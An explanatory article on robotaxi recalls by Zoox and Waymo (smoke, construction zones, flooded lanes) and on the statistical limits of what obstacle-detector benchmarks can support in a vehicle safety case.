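On June 20, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was injured, and Zoox found no similar events. The company recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The report's cause field is blank.

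Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* lists blocked ambulances among the problems. A stop that protects the vehicle can therefore endanger other people if it happens in the wrong place.

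NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles. Six times in April, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes with active construction. The report attributes the defect to wrongly prioritising other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. It does not specify which applied to each of the seven vehicles, and it too leaves the separate cause field blank.

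Neither of these reports mentions an OOD detector, so it is unclear from them whether one would have helped. They do describe kinds of novelty that an obstacle detector may not cover. Smoke has no firm outline. A construction zone may consist entirely of familiar objects, such as cones and signs, in an arrangement that changes which lanes are open, so a detector that looks for unknown classes could give every cone a low OOD score.

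Waymo's remedy includes a graded response to uncertainty. The new software recognises construction zones better and reduces speed when the vehicle detects that it may be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available.

In another recall, the vehicle's response after detection was inadequate. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads a Waymo vehicle might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. A test that counted only alarms would have marked such an encounter as a success. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy.

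### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's recall or accuracy as its level of safety. A detector with a 99% success rate can still leave serious hazards, depending on how often the vehicle meets unknown objects and how it responds to them.

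Even a perfect benchmark result supports only a modest claim. If a detector catches all *n* independent test objects, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/*n*. The SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track contains 388 obstacles, as Shoeb and colleagues report, so catching all of them would give a bound of about 0.8%. But the 388 obstacles are repeated appearances of only 31 different ones. If a detector finds a particular stuffed toy once, it will probably find it again, so the 31 types may be the real independent units. The bound is then about 10% (9.2% by the exact formula). Missing just one type would raise it to about 14%.

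More photographs of the same objects would not lower the 10% bound. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, a team would need a detector that catches about 300 independent types of object without a miss, and for 0.1% about 3,000. Each bound also assumes that the test objects are a random sample of what the vehicle will meet, but benchmark designers chose them by hand.

The same formula applies to false alarms. To claim with 95% confidence that a vehicle makes fewer than one needless emergency stop per 1,000 hours, a team needs about 3,000 hours of representative driving without a needless stop. Alarms cluster in particular places and weather, so those hours have to cover many roads and seasons.

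In a safety case, engineers can therefore claim measured results under stated conditions, but not that the vehicle detects unknown objects in general. For example, they might claim that in daylight, on dry urban roads at up to 50 km/h, one software version stopped in time for 58 of 60 staged obstacle types and made no needless emergency stop in 3,000 hours. Hodge and colleagues add that the vehicle must keep checking the safety case's assumptions in service and log any violations. If engineers retrain the network, its scores can shift, so they have to set the thresholds again and repeat both measurements.
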